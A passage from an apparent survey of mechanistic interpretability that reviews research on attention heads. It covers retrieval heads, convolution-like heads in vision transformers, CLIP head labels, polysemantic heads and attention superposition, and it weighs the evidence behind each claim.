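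A kernel keeps much the same shape for different queries and moves along with the reading position. If content made no difference, the head would compute

output(n) = Σ_d p(d) W_OV xₙ₋d

where d is the distance back from position n. This is a convolution with a grid as long as the text so far. It is a restricted one, because the weights p are all positive. A single head can smooth its input but cannot subtract one neighbour from another, as the edge detector with weights −1, 0 and 1 does. A head also applies the same distance weights to every feature, whereas a convolutional layer has a separate grid for each pair of features. And content does make some difference, through c.

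Broad kernels reduce that difference. The sum Σ pⱼcⱼ is an average over many tokens, and if their contents are independent, its variance is at most Σ pⱼ² times that of a single c. For a kernel spread evenly over 100 tokens, Σ pⱼ² is 1/100, so the standard deviation is at most a tenth of that of a single c. One can therefore treat the sum as a constant for a given kind of text, so each token's contribution hardly depends on the other tokens.

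Six of the 12 heads in GPT-2 small's first layer (0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10) have similar, slowly fading kernels, so their outputs can be added together. Their combined input to a neuron in the first MLP layer is roughly

Σᵢ pᵢ t(xᵢ)

where t(x) is a token's total effect on that neuron through the six OV circuits, calculated from the weights. Each token in effect casts a vote, and recent votes count for more. About 100 of the layer's 3,072 neurons receive especially strong votes from some token, and the great majority of these respond to a topic, a language or a sentiment.

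Neuron 704, for example, receives positive contributions from "favour", "centre" and "Labour" and negative ones from "favor", "center" and "color", so it distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. The texts that activate it most are price lists full of "£" signs, so someone could easily mislabel it a currency neuron. The weights explain it better here because they also show which tokens contribute negatively.

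These six heads and the neurons they feed form a two-step circuit that summarises context, and its weights are about as readable as those in InceptionV1. However, the approximation is rough. It fixes the query to the word "the", and it may be off by as much as 25 per cent on ordinary prose for heads 6 and 8, which emphasise keywords. The evidence comes from examining weights, not from interventions, and the method is less reliable in later layers, where the model computes its own positional information, such as the number of the current sentence.

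### Retrieval heads

Averaging loses details, so a model that has to quote one sentence from a long document needs another mechanism. To find it, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024, *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*) hid a short statement (the "needle") in an unrelated text of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and asked the model about it. A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that it copies. A head counts as copying a token if its highest attention weight is on that token in the needle when the model produces the same token. A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9.

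In models from four families, about 3 to 6 per cent of heads had an average score above 0.1. Masking the 50 highest-scoring heads brought every model's test score below 50 per cent, while masking random heads lowered it much less. With some of the high-scoring heads masked, a model might include the sandwich from "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park" but leave out the park, and with more masked, it made up an answer.

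The same heads remained after further training for longer texts or for chat, with correlations above 0.8 between the scores of a base model and those of the models trained from it. Between model families, the correlations were below 0.1, but as with induction heads, the same type of head can recur in different models without being in the same location.

Later work suggests that the set of retrieval heads is less fixed. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) identified the active heads for each new token in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 13 were active at a time, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads were active at some point. Masking the heads active at each step did more damage than masking the same number of the usual top heads. This comparison favours the active heads, because the researchers chose them for attending to the token the model was about to produce.

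Which heads count as retrieval heads also depends on how they are scored. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) compared two scoring methods and found that the sets of heads they identified overlapped by only 47 per cent in OLMo-2-7B and 22 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. Even so, masking the 87 heads found in OLMo-2 reduced accuracy from 100 per cent to zero, while masking 87 random heads had no effect.

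Bayram also examined how these heads use position. OLMo-2 encodes position by rotating pairs of numbers in its queries and keys, as does the model with the handmade induction circuit. Deleting the 32 slowest-rotating of the 128 dimensions in the retrieval heads cut accuracy to 18 per cent, compared with 98 per cent after deleting 32 random dimensions. Slow pairs change little over long distances, so they suit a head that has to match content far away. The handmade previous-token heads depended mainly on the fast pairs.

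In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) trained models with either many narrow heads or a few wide ones, keeping the total size the same. On inputs of 4,000 to 256,000 tokens, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 51 out of 100 with the widest heads and 36 with the narrowest. Models with wider heads had a similar number of retrieval heads, each with more dimensions. In smaller models, widening only the queries and keys seemed to help more than widening only the values, which suggests that finding the right place in the text is harder than copying what is there. Most of the retrieval heads existed before the models had trained on any long texts.

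Models with wider heads still made clear gains when all the attention matrices were frozen during the long-text training. The other parts of the model must therefore have learned to give the heads more useful inputs, and a list of retrieval heads leaves those parts out. *HydraHead* (2026) offers some evidence that the chain of heads is short. The researchers replaced heads' outputs to find the ones that retrieval needs. The search settled after about two rounds, and a small set of heads accounted for almost all the effect.

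A head that attends to the right place may also contribute nothing. In models that answer questions about a collection of images, *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) distinguishes heads that attend to the relevant image from heads that write recoverable information about it. Between 35 and 47 heads in each model did both, while 53 to 65 only attended to the image and a similar number only wrote information about it.

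Retrieval heads are therefore best described as a set of components with a common effect. Nobody in this work has shown which features make them attend to the needle, as Kamath and colleagues did for "Aunt Sally", or traced how the question reaches their queries. Retrieval heads work over much longer distances than the other heads in this section, since the line-break experiments used lines of at most 150 characters and GPT-2's context window holds only 1,024 tokens. But they copy short passages, and how a model condenses thousands of tokens into something like the plot of a novel remains unexplained.

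## Attention heads in image models

Researchers can train a convolutional network and a transformer on the same labeled photographs, so image models allow the most direct comparison of the two designs. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a vector. Most vision transformers also have a class token, an extra position with no patch, whose final vector the model uses to predict the label. Unlike in GPT-2, every position can attend to every other.

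### Building a convolution out of heads

*On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers* (Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi, 2019) proved that an attention layer with enough heads can compute anything a convolutional layer can. The construction uses one head for each position in the convolution's kernel, so a three-by-three kernel requires nine heads.

Each head has to attend to one fixed offset, such as the pixel up and to the left. Let δ be the offset from the reading pixel to the pixel being read, and let Δ be the offset the head should attend to. The head ignores what the image contains and uses the score

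score(δ) = −α‖δ − Δ‖²

where α sets how sharply the head focuses. The score is highest, at zero, when δ = Δ. If α is 1, softmax gives that pixel a weight of 0.32 and each of its four nearest neighbours 0.12. If α is 5, the pixel gets 0.97, and the weight approaches 1 as α grows.

An attention head can produce this score because the square expands into a dot product:

−α‖δ − Δ‖² = −α(1, −2Δ₁, −2Δ₂) · (‖δ‖², δ₁, δ₂) − α‖Δ‖²

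The first vector belongs to the head and the second describes the offset. The last term is the same for every pixel, so softmax cancels it. Once each head h attends only to its own offset Δ_h, the layer's output at pixel q is

output(q) = Σ_h W_OV,h x(q + Δ_h) + b

This is the formula for a convolution, in which each head's OV circuit supplies the weights for one position in the grid. The edge detector with weights −1, 0 and 1 needs two heads, one to multiply the left pixel by −1 and one to multiply the right pixel by 1. The five-by-five grids of the curve circuit in InceptionV1 would need 25 heads.

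The proof assumes that the model encodes relative position and that the heads are wide enough. Standard transformers divide a layer's dimensions among its heads. Nine heads that share 576 dimensions have 64 each, so the proof guarantees only 64 output channels.

If the heads are wide enough, none of them has to attend to only one pixel, as long as weighted sums of their attention patterns can isolate each position in the convolution's grid. Suppose one head attends equally to the left pixel and the centre, and another attends only to the centre. Twice the first pattern minus the second isolates the left pixel. A layer can therefore carry out a convolution even if its individual attention patterns don't look like one.

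### What trained layers learned

Cordonnier and colleagues tested whether training leads to such a layer by training models with six attention layers of nine heads each on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. In one model, every head used the score above, with a learned offset and sharpness. The heads started at random offsets and spread out into a grid around the reading pixel. They stayed close to it in the first two layers, while some heads in deeper layers read from further away. The model was 93.8 per cent accurate, the same as the convolutional network ResNet18, but it needed more than five times as much computation.

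This was a lenient test because the formula forces every head to attend to a small area at a fixed offset. The researchers also trained a model that learned its own position vectors. Some heads in the first two layers, and to some extent the third, still learned to attend to single pixels at fixed offsets. Other heads had broad patterns that no convolution with a small grid would have.

In the most realistic model, attention could depend on content as well as position. Some heads in the second and third layers attended at a fixed offset from the query pixel, whatever the image showed. Other heads relied more on content. This model was harder to train and reached only 87.1 per cent accuracy.

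Trained layers therefore imitated convolution in part, mainly near the input. The evidence concerns where the heads attend, not whether their OV circuits contain filters like those of a convolutional network. A further experiment suggests the models do not need the complete grid. In a variant whose heads could attend to stretched areas, the researchers removed 15 of the 54 heads because those heads attended to very thin strips or to everything equally. Five of the six layers then had too few heads to express a three-by-three convolution, yet accuracy recovered after a little more training.

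Other researchers have built models that use attention's ability to perform convolution. *ConViT* (2021) describes a vision transformer in which most attention layers can start out as convolutions, and *Transformed CNNs* (2021) describes converting the layers of a trained convolutional network into attention layers.

### Early and late heads

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), the paper that introduced the vision transformer, measured how far each head reads. A head's attention distance is the average over images and reading positions i of

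Σⱼ aᵢⱼ ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖

where aᵢⱼ is the attention weight and pᵢ and pⱼ are the places of the two patches in the image. In the lowest layers, some heads attended to most of the image and others only to nearby patches. The short-range heads were less pronounced in models that first passed the image through a convolutional network, which suggests that they do a similar job to early convolutions.

In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) found both local and long-range heads in the early layers of models trained on about 300 million images, and only long-range heads in the highest layers. When they trained large models on the much smaller ImageNet collection alone, the early heads did not become local, and the models performed much worse. A convolutional network's design makes its early layers local from the start, while a large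 transformer has to learn local attention from data.

They also compared the two designs layer by layer. For each layer, they made a table of how similarly it represents every pair of images. They then centred the tables and calculated the cosine similarity between those of two layers. The lower half of a ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of a vision transformer's, and the upper half resembled the next third. The transformer's last layers were less like any of the ResNet's. The transformer's layers were also much more similar to one another than the ResNet's were, partly because the residual stream carries information forward from early layers. In models trained without the residual connection around one block, the layers before and after that block had little in common.

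Raghu and colleagues linked these similarities to particular heads by comparing groups of first-layer heads with the ResNet's early layers. The most local heads were the most similar, and similarity fell steadily as attention distance grew. This is indirect evidence that local heads function like early convolutions, because the similarity score does not show whether two layers contain the same features, and a head that attends to nearby patches may not attend to a fixed offset. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) describes single heads more fully by also measuring the entropy of their attention, which is low when a head focuses on a few patches and high when it spreads its attention evenly.

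Evidence about what such early heads detect is limited. *Vision Transformers Exhibit Human-Like Biases* (2025) reports that three heads in the second layer of a vision transformer specialised in edges after fine-tuning on either of two tasks. The fine-tuning method, LoRA, trains only a small set of added weights, so these heads may have formed before fine-tuning, and finding them after both tasks is weak evidence that they recur.

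### A claim that filters and heads learn alike

In *Unified CNNs and transformers underlying learning mechanism reveals multi-head attention modus vivendi*, Koresh, Gross and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that convolutional networks and vision transformers share one learning mechanism. They studied a small transformer with seven blocks of four heads, trained on the 100 categories of CIFAR-100.

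To measure a single unit, the researchers froze the model up to a chosen block, trained a new classifier on that block's output, and silenced every input to the classifier except that unit. They then recorded how strongly the classifier favoured each of the 100 possible answers for images of each category. They searched the resulting table for clusters, which are small sets of categories whose images led the classifier to favour answers from the same set. They treated other large entries as noise.

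A typical unit picked out a few small clusters, as earlier research had found for convolutional filters. The signal-to-noise ratio rose from 1.74 after the first block to 3.28 after the last. The heads also specialised. In the last block, 74 categories appeared at least twice as often in one head's clusters as in any other head's, and related categories tended to be concentrated in the same head's clusters.

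The specialisation is a real finding about this model, but the evidence for a shared mechanism is weak. A network whose accuracy improves from layer to layer must also separate the categories better at each layer, whatever computation it uses. Because the measure refers only to categories, a unit for dogs' fur and a unit for dogs' heads could produce nearly the same table. The units are also much less clean than curve detectors. In the last block, the average table had 417 large entries outside its clusters, and the signal stood out only after the researchers pooled 256 units.

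A second paper from the group, *Low-latency vision transformers via large-scale multi-head attention* (Gross, Halevi and colleagues, 2025), qualifies the claim. The group varied the number of heads in the last block from 4 to 32, and accuracy stayed at about 81 per cent. They concluded that a layer with many heads does not depend on each head having its own set of categories, and that the mechanism differs quantitatively from that of convolutional networks.

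Another of their experiments is better evidence that convolutional and attention layers can do the same job. A model with five convolutional layers followed by two transformer blocks was about as accurate as the original with its seven blocks. When most of the convolutions came after the transformer blocks, accuracy fell well below 80 per cent. Convolutions can apparently replace early attention, as the local heads suggest. But this result does not show that the two learn the same features or circuits.

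### Heads for shape, colour and place

The CLIP model has two parts, one for images and one for text, trained so that a picture and its caption produce similar vectors. Researchers can therefore compare an image head's output with written descriptions, which makes these heads unusually easy to label.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used the fact that CLIP's image vector is a sum of contributions. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the direct contribution of one head reading one patch i is

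cᵢ = P (aᵢ W_OV xᵢ)

where aᵢ is the attention weight from the class token to the patch and P is the matrix that converts the result into the space shared with text. In the three vision transformers they tested, most of the direct effect came from the last four attention layers. Replacing the direct contributions of all the MLPs with averages lowered the accuracy of one model, ViT-L, only from 75.3 to 74.1 per cent.

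They then labelled each of the 64 heads in those layers of ViT-L. From a pool of 3,498 descriptions, an algorithm chose the one along whose direction the head's output varied most between images. It removed that direction from the output and repeated the search. Some heads got lists with an obvious theme:

| Head | Label | Some of the descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 22.1 | shapes | semicircular arch, isosceles triangle, oval |
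| 22.11 | colours | charcoal grey, sepia, red |
| 23.12 | textures | pointillism, woven basket, quilted fabric |
| 23.10 | counting | six subjects, four people, the number 3 |
| 21.11 | geographical location | Arizona desert, Rio de Janeiro, Seoul |

With 60 descriptions per head, the directions captured most of what the model needs. Accuracy was still 72.8 per cent when the researchers kept only the parts of the heads' outputs along those directions and replaced everything else with averages.

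The labels also led to a successful prediction. The Waterbirds test shows birds against backgrounds that may not match their habitat, such as a waterbird on land, and models often classify the bird by its background. Gandelsman and colleagues removed the direct contributions of heads labelled as responding to location. In ViT-L, accuracy on the hardest group of images rose from 47.7 to 72.9 per cent. Removing ten random heads gave 57.7 per cent in the best of five attempts, so part of the gain may not depend on choosing the right heads. A larger model, ViT-H, gained only about six percentage points.

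Some labels are less certain than they look. The descriptions for the "counting" head include written numbers as well as groups of objects, so the head may respond to numbers in general. The algorithm can find only themes in its pool of descriptions, and the researchers had added some descriptions to cover patterns they had already noticed. Some heads had no clear theme.

These heads do well on the test of meaning and fairly well on interventions, but they are far from complete circuits. The method describes what a late head writes directly into the final vector. It does not explain why the head attends to certain patches, or how earlier layers detect part of an arch in a patch.

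### Same or different

Judging whether two objects are the same requires a relation that does not depend on any particular shape or colour. Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, studied how vision transformers learn to do this. In the simpler task, the model receives an image of two objects, each with one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours, and classifies whether they match in both respects. In the harder task, the image contains two pairs, and the model determines whether both pairs show the same relation. If the objects match in one pair but differ in the other, for example, the correct answer is "different". CLIP models fine-tuned on these tasks were at least 97 per cent accurate on new images.

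In the first half of CLIP's layers, patches attended mostly to other patches of the same object. Attention between the two objects peaked around the fifth or sixth layer. In the harder task, attention between the two pairs peaked later, as expected if the model compared objects before pairs.

Lepori and colleagues tested each stage by intervention. In the early layers, they found separate sets of directions for shape and colour. By copying the colour of an object in one image to an object in another, they could change the model's answer from "different" to "same" without disturbing the shape. These edits no longer worked from the fifth layer on, apparently because the model had already used the information.

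They also inserted made-up colours and shapes. The comparison worked well for sums of real colour or shape vectors, less well for mixtures of two real ones, and not at all for random vectors. The relation is therefore abstract enough to cover some unfamiliar values, but not arbitrary ones.

In the harder task, the model represented "same" and "different" as directions that did not depend on the objects. Adding the "different" direction to a matching pair's representation at the fifth layer made the model treat the pair as different. Adding the "same" direction instead had little effect, as expected.

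Some other models lacked these two stages. A model trained from scratch on the simpler task scored 76.5 per cent on new images. Its score rose to 93.9 per cent when the researchers added a training penalty that pushed attention to stay within objects at first and move between them later. On the harder task, a model trained from scratch performed at chance. It reached 94.1 per cent only with both that penalty and a second one that kept shape and colour apart.

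This is stronger evidence of relational abstraction than the dog-head circuit in InceptionV1, whose weights apply only to parts of dogs. But Lepori and colleagues identified only the layers where the computation happens, and left finding the heads and MLPs that carry it out to future research. After the sixth layer, object patches also attended mostly to background patches, which suggests that the model continues processing in parts of the image unrelated to the objects.

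### Left and right

The clearest weight-level account comes from a much smaller model. Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026), in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, trained a model like CLIP on images that were each a single row of ten pixels. Each image contained one or two objects, represented by numbers, and had a caption such as "17 is on the left of 19". For their main analysis, they reduced the image and text encoders to one attention layer each, with four heads and no MLP.

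If the class token attended equally to both objects, such a model could not tell left from right. Each pixel's vector is the sum of an object vector e and a position vector p. With A on the left and B on the right, the two values add up to

W_OV(e_A + p_left) + W_OV(e_B + p_right)

Swapping A and B gives the same total. The heads therefore have to attend unequally. To see how they do so, Yamamoto and colleagues split the main part of the attention score from the class token c to pixel j into four terms:

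e_cᵀW_QK eⱼ + e_cᵀW_QK pⱼ + p_cᵀW_QK eⱼ + p_cᵀW_QK pⱼ

The second term mattered most. Since the attending token is always the class token, this term consists of ten fixed numbers, one per pixel, computable from the trained weights. In one head, these numbers rise from left to right, so the head attends more to whichever object is further right. The other three heads attend more to the left.

Suppose the position term rises by 0.3 per pixel from left to right, and the head also scores object 19 higher than object 17 by 0.5. If the objects are five pixels apart, position adds 1.5 more to the score of the object on the right, so that object scores higher whichever one it is. If they are one pixel apart, position adds only 0.3 more, so the head attends more to object 19 even when it is on the left. In the real heads, position likewise determined which object got more attention on some images,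 and identity did on others.

When the researchers set the second term to zero, the model could still identify the objects, but its accuracy at telling left from right fell to near 50 per cent. Removing position from the values had the same effect, so the model needs position in both circuits. The rule also worked for pairs of objects the model had never seen together, especially when training included many kinds of object. Varying the layouts made little difference. In images of four by four pixels, the model was 98 per cent accurate on new pairs and had the same slope from left to right.

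Both readable weights and an intervention that had the predicted effect support this account. Its main weakness is that the model is small. When captions used both "left" and "right", the text half needed a second layer, and Yamamoto and colleagues could not explain how the two layers worked together. They found signs of the slope in a model with several layers and MLPs, but have not tested for it in a large model trained on photographs.

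### Circuits in full-sized vision transformers

No one seems to have traced a circuit in a full-sized vision transformer down to its weights as thoroughly as researchers did with the curve circuit in InceptionV1. Two methods from 2025 and 2026 come closest, but each omits something needed for the comparison with convolutional networks.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes sparse autoencoders trained on every layer of three vision transformers. People labelled about 6,600 of the features. The second layer of one model had curve detectors, each tuned to one angle, that together covered all angles, similar to the InceptionV1 family, which covers nearly all of them. This is good evidence that curve detectors form in both transformers and convolutional networks.

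Cutting the image into patches affects other early features. One detects L-shaped corners, but only when the corner lies within a single patch. A convolutional layer that moves its grid one pixel at a time has no patch boundaries.

The same study connects features into circuits, which on average reproduced the model's behaviour much better than randomly chosen features did. But each connection is only a gradient-based estimate of how much one feature affects the next. The method averages each feature over all the patches and skips the attention heads to keep the circuits small enough to read. It therefore cannot show which heads assemble a curve from its segments, or whether they read from fixed offsets as in the construction of Cordonnier and colleagues.

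Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, include attention heads in their circuits. To find the circuit for a category such as "zebra", they compare a photograph with a version in which an image editor has replaced the zebra with plausible background. They then patch the connections between heads and MLPs one at a time and keep those that the classification depends on. The circuits were up to ten times smaller than those from earlier methods. They also found circuits behind typographic attacks, in which a written word in a picture causes CLIP to misidentify what the picture shows. Suppressing the signal along those connections helped to defend the model.

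As in the name-completion circuit, the effects of these connections have been measured, but the information they carry is mostly unknown. To make the search manageable, Żukowska and colleagues also merged the inputs to all the heads in a layer into one. Their diagrams can therefore show that an earlier head affects a layer's attention, but not which head in that layer receives the information, or whether the information changes where that head attends or what it copies.

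## Heads with several jobs, and jobs shared among heads

Most circuits found so far in language models consist of attention heads, because heads are easy to locate, switch off and replace. But a transformer's designers decide how many heads each layer has, and training does not require each head to do exactly one job. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that neural networks do not divide naturally into their architectural parts, whether neurons, heads or layers. If so, a circuit diagram with heads as its nodes may merge several computations into one node or split one computation among several nodes.

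InceptionV1 had the same problem, since some of its neurons respond to both cats and cars, and researchers dealt with it by looking for features instead of neurons. The equivalent for attention would be an attentional feature, a unit that applies one describable rule for moving information between positions. Luger and colleagues expect such a unit to look roughly like an attention head, but they know of no method that extracts these units from an attention layer as well as transcoders extract features from an MLP layer.

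### A head with three jobs

One of the heads that measure line width in Claude 3.5 Haiku attends from each newline to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found two more behaviours in its attention patterns on ordinary text. The model's tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second token to the first. It also links the pieces of long words, attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

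The three behaviours might be one, because tokens that look different to a person can produce similar activations. To check this, the researchers collected the pairs of positions for which the head's output was largest. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which vectors vary most, to the head's queries, keys and outputs. In all three analyses, the years, words and newlines formed separate clusters. The researchers took the labels from fixed rules about the tokens, such as "a three-digit number straight after a 1", and not from the analysis. Few of the texts they browsed contained anything outside the three behaviours.

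The same analysis produced one continuous cloud for the answer-selection head. Luger and colleagues treat such pictures as hints, because clusters can separate along directions that don't affect the attention score, and real differences can lie in directions the analysis leaves out. A better test, which they have not yet done, would be to build three heads with one behaviour each and show that the three together reproduce the original head's output.

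Identifying a head's job is also easier than predicting exactly when the head will do it. When the text contains a year, the QK attributions pair a feature for the token "1" with a feature for the three digits that follow, which suggests a rule covering every year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues tried different years in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. They do not explain this cutoff, which neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had suggested. They found it only by varying the input systematically, much as Olah's team tested the curve detectors by drawing curves at many orientations.

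### Several jobs without superposition

A neuron that responds to cats and cars sends later layers the same signal for both. If its activation is z and its output weights are the vector w, it writes

z w

This signal can change in size but not in direction, so later layers need other neurons to distinguish a cat from a car. Spreading the distinction over several neurons in this way is superposition.

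A head that reads from position j with attention weight a writes

a W_OV xⱼ

The direction of this vector depends on what the head reads. Suppose W_OV turns the token "1" into (1, 0, 0), "interpret" into (0, 1, 0) and a newline into (0, 0, 1). A later component that reads only the first number will respond to years and receive nothing from the head's other two jobs, so the jobs are not in superposition even though the head is polysemantic.

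Luger and colleagues make this point in general terms but do not know whether it applies to the line-width head. Each of its three jobs could also be spread over other heads. If none of them is, the head is less of an obstacle than a polysemantic neuron, because it amounts to three smaller heads that share one set of matrices.

### One job spread over several heads

Attention superposition is the hypothesis that a layer packs more attentional features into its heads than it has heads, by spreading each feature over several of them. In January 2024, Anthropic described a toy model of this, with five attentional features and only two heads. Each feature f has its own attention pattern A_f and its own OV circuit W_f. Training gives each feature a pair of numbers, m_f, which sets how much of it goes into each head. Multiplying out the two heads gives an output of

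ReLU( Σ_f Σ_g (m_f · m_g) A_f X W_g )

where X holds the vectors at all positions. The correct output contains only the terms in which f and g are the same feature. In the other terms, one feature's attention pattern moves information through another feature's OV circuit. These unwanted terms cannot all vanish, because five directions in a plane cannot all be perpendicular. They do little harm if the OV circuits are mostly zeros, and Anthropic tended to see superposition only in that case.

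The toy model mixes ready-made attention patterns, whereas a real head must compute its pattern with softmax. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* explains that Anthropic had trained an earlier toy model on cases like "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", which a single head mixes up. But Anthropic later concluded that the heads in this earlier model were dividing the task between them, which is not clearly superposition.

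*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* describes transformers trained on artificial sequences for which the researchers knew the correct computation in advance. Each sequence combined several independent processes, and the model stored each process in its own set of directions, perpendicular to the others. Some heads also specialised in one process, but others shared a process or contributed to several. Individual attention patterns could look meaningless even when the heads' combined output matched the theory precisely. The researchers recovered each process's computation by combining the attention patterns with the information the OV circuits moved.

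Heads in a trained transformer can therefore share jobs. It is harder to establish whether this happens in language models, because nobody knows in advance what their heads should be computing.

### Multi-token transcoders

In April 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, reported signs of attention superposition in an 18-layer transformer at Anthropic. They had trained multi-token transcoders, each of which imitates one layer with 100,000 features. Unlike an ordinary transcoder, a multi-token transcoder can move its features between positions:

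1. At each position j, an encoder calculates the strength z_f(j) of every feature f.
2. Each feature gets its own attention pattern, which is a weighted sum of the patterns of the layer's original heads. Training sets the weights, ℓ_fh, and they stay the same for every text.
3. The transcoder uses this pattern to carry the feature's strength to other positions, where it writes along a learned direction d_f.

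With aʰᵢⱼ for the attention weight of head h from position i to position j, the output is

output(i) = Σ_f Σⱼ ( Σ_h ℓ_fh aʰᵢⱼ ) z_f(j) d_f

Many of the features had clear attention patterns. One attends to surprising items, such as an occasional 2 in a list of 1s. Others perform induction, mainly through heads already known for it. Because the weights ℓ_fh can be negative, a feature can attend negatively to a token, which a single attention pattern cannot do. A common type of feature attends positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. Jermyn and colleagues were not sure what these features do, but suggested they may work like edge detectors that compare neighbouring tokens instead of pixels.

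To test for superposition, the researchers trained other transcoders in which each feature could use only one head. If each job were done by a single head, this restriction should make little difference. But the restricted transcoders usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same reconstruction error as the unrestricted ones. Their features were also harder to interpret, and more often attended between tokens that seemed unrelated.

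In a second experiment, the researchers looked for sharing between layers. They trained sparse autoencoders on the heads' value vectors, which hold what each head would copy from a position if it attended there. They trained one autoencoder on layer 4, one on layer 10, and one on both. For the same error, the joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features as the two separate ones combined.

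This shows that the heads in the two layers have access to much of the same information, but not that they process it together. The residual stream carries information past both layers, so a joint autoencoder could save features even if the heads in layer 4 and layer 10 did unrelated things with it. The choice of layers may also matter, since the team picked the two with the clearest induction heads. The single-head experiment is more direct evidence, but Jermyn and colleagues described even that as a "moderate update" towards attention superposition. They presented all of these results as preliminary, like work one might share at a lab meeting.

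### Why no example counts as confirmed

In May 2026, Luger and colleagues wrote that they suspected some attentional features were spread across heads but had "no confirmed example in a real LLM". Jermyn and Luger worked on both this and the earlier report. The two do not contradict each other, because the 2025 experiments measured how well whole layers can be described with and without sharing. A confirmed example would be a particular behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but clear when a few heads are viewed together.

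The heads that count characters do not qualify, because each makes sense alone, even though they produce an accurate count only in combination. Ordinary division of labour like this could partly explain why a transcoder does worse when each feature is limited to one head. For example, if two induction heads each did half of the copying for a certain word, the transcoder would need two features instead of one, even though both heads are easy to understand.

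He, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a real example of this in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. They replaced the heads of Pythia-160M with thousands of smaller units and traced each unit's output back to the original heads. One unit performs induction only for the word "you" and draws almost equally on heads 5.0 and 5.7, both of which are recognisable induction heads.

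Across the whole model, about half the units drew at least 90 per cent of their output from a single original head. A quarter needed two heads to reach that level, an eighth needed three, and the remaining eighth needed more. Elsewhere, the paper puts the share of units spread across several heads at about 25 per cent, which fits these figures only if "several" means at least three. Many units therefore overlap with more than one head, but the figures don't measure how many of those heads would be hard to interpret alone.

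*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* comes closer to a confirmed example. Its authors trained a language model with four layers of six heads and split each weight matrix W into simple pieces:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Each piece reads along one direction, v_c, and writes along another, u_c. The method favours pieces that the model needs for as few inputs as possible, and it ignores the boundaries between heads. Most of the pieces in the attention layers had a specific role and spanned several heads. For example, one piece of a query matrix responds to certain verbs, such as "is", and interacts with a piece of a key matrix to detect "it" followed by such a verb.

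The researchers say this may be the first satisfying decomposition of attention computations that involve several heads. But the model has only 67 million parameters, and a piece that spans several heads could still have a visible effect in each of them.

Luger and colleagues also describe a possible case in which many heads each contribute weakly to a behaviour but seem to do something else whenever they attend strongly. The usual way to interpret a head, looking at its strongest examples, would never reveal this shared job.

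### What each method replaces

Researchers have tried several ways to break an attention layer into better units. The methods differ mainly in how much of the original layer they keep:

| Method | What it learns | What it keeps from the model | Does it address why the model attends where it does? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-output sparse autoencoder | Features of the layer's finished output | The whole attention computation | No |
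| Multi-token transcoder | What to move, and which heads' patterns to combine | The original attention patterns | No |
| Low-Rank Sparse Attention | Thousands of small heads with new queries and keys | Only the layer's input and the output to imitate | Partly |
| QK diagonalisation | Matched pairs of query and key features | The head's query and key vectors, and what it copies | Yes |

Attention-output autoencoders are the easiest to train, because they need activations from only one position at a time. Kissane and colleagues used them to find the features that track names on either side of "and". But these autoencoders show a feature only at the position where it arrives, and the heads that contribute to it can change from prompt to prompt. Jermyn and colleagues added these features to attribution graphs and found them only moderately useful, since many were predictable from the rest of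 the graph.

The team preferred multi-token transcoders, which show both ends of the movement. Their comparison also suggests that "where to attend" and "what to copy" are not entirely separate problems, as the division into QK and OV circuits would imply, because what a layer moves seems in practice to depend on where it moves it. When the team took features from an ordinary autoencoder and moved each one through a single head, the results were substantially harder to interpret than those of a transcoder that learned both parts together. The single-head approach also gave a similar or worse trade-off between error and the number of active features on most settings.

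Low-Rank Sparse Attention, a method from He and colleagues, replaces the heads in each layer with many more units. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 units replace each layer's 12 heads, and 64 of them are active at each token. In Llama 3.1-8B, about 32,000 units replace 32 heads. Each unit copies along a single direction, so its output at any position is one number times a fixed vector, like a neuron's. That number is a sum of contributions from earlier positions, and a researcher can list those contributions.

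The units include narrower versions of known heads, such as induction units for surnames, successor units and copy-suppression units. Some units in Llama 3.1-8B handle arithmetic. For "36 + 62 =", three of them fetch the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers that end in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers that end in 6, 7 or 8. Each unit is easy to describe, but only the three together identify the number as 36.

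He and his colleagues also wanted each unit to attend according to a simple match, but performance fell sharply when they gave the queries and keys fewer dimensions than the original heads had. They therefore kept full-sized queries and keys and made the units share them, in groups of 64 for Pythia-160M. Because of this sharing, it is uncertain whether each unit can be understood independently. Most of the units were also inactive, and early attempts to find units that compose through their queries or keys failed. Such composition links a previous-token head to an induction head, and without it the units do not form a circuit. The attention nodes in Neuronpedia's graphs for Qwen3-1.7B are units of the same type, combined with transcoders for the MLP layers.

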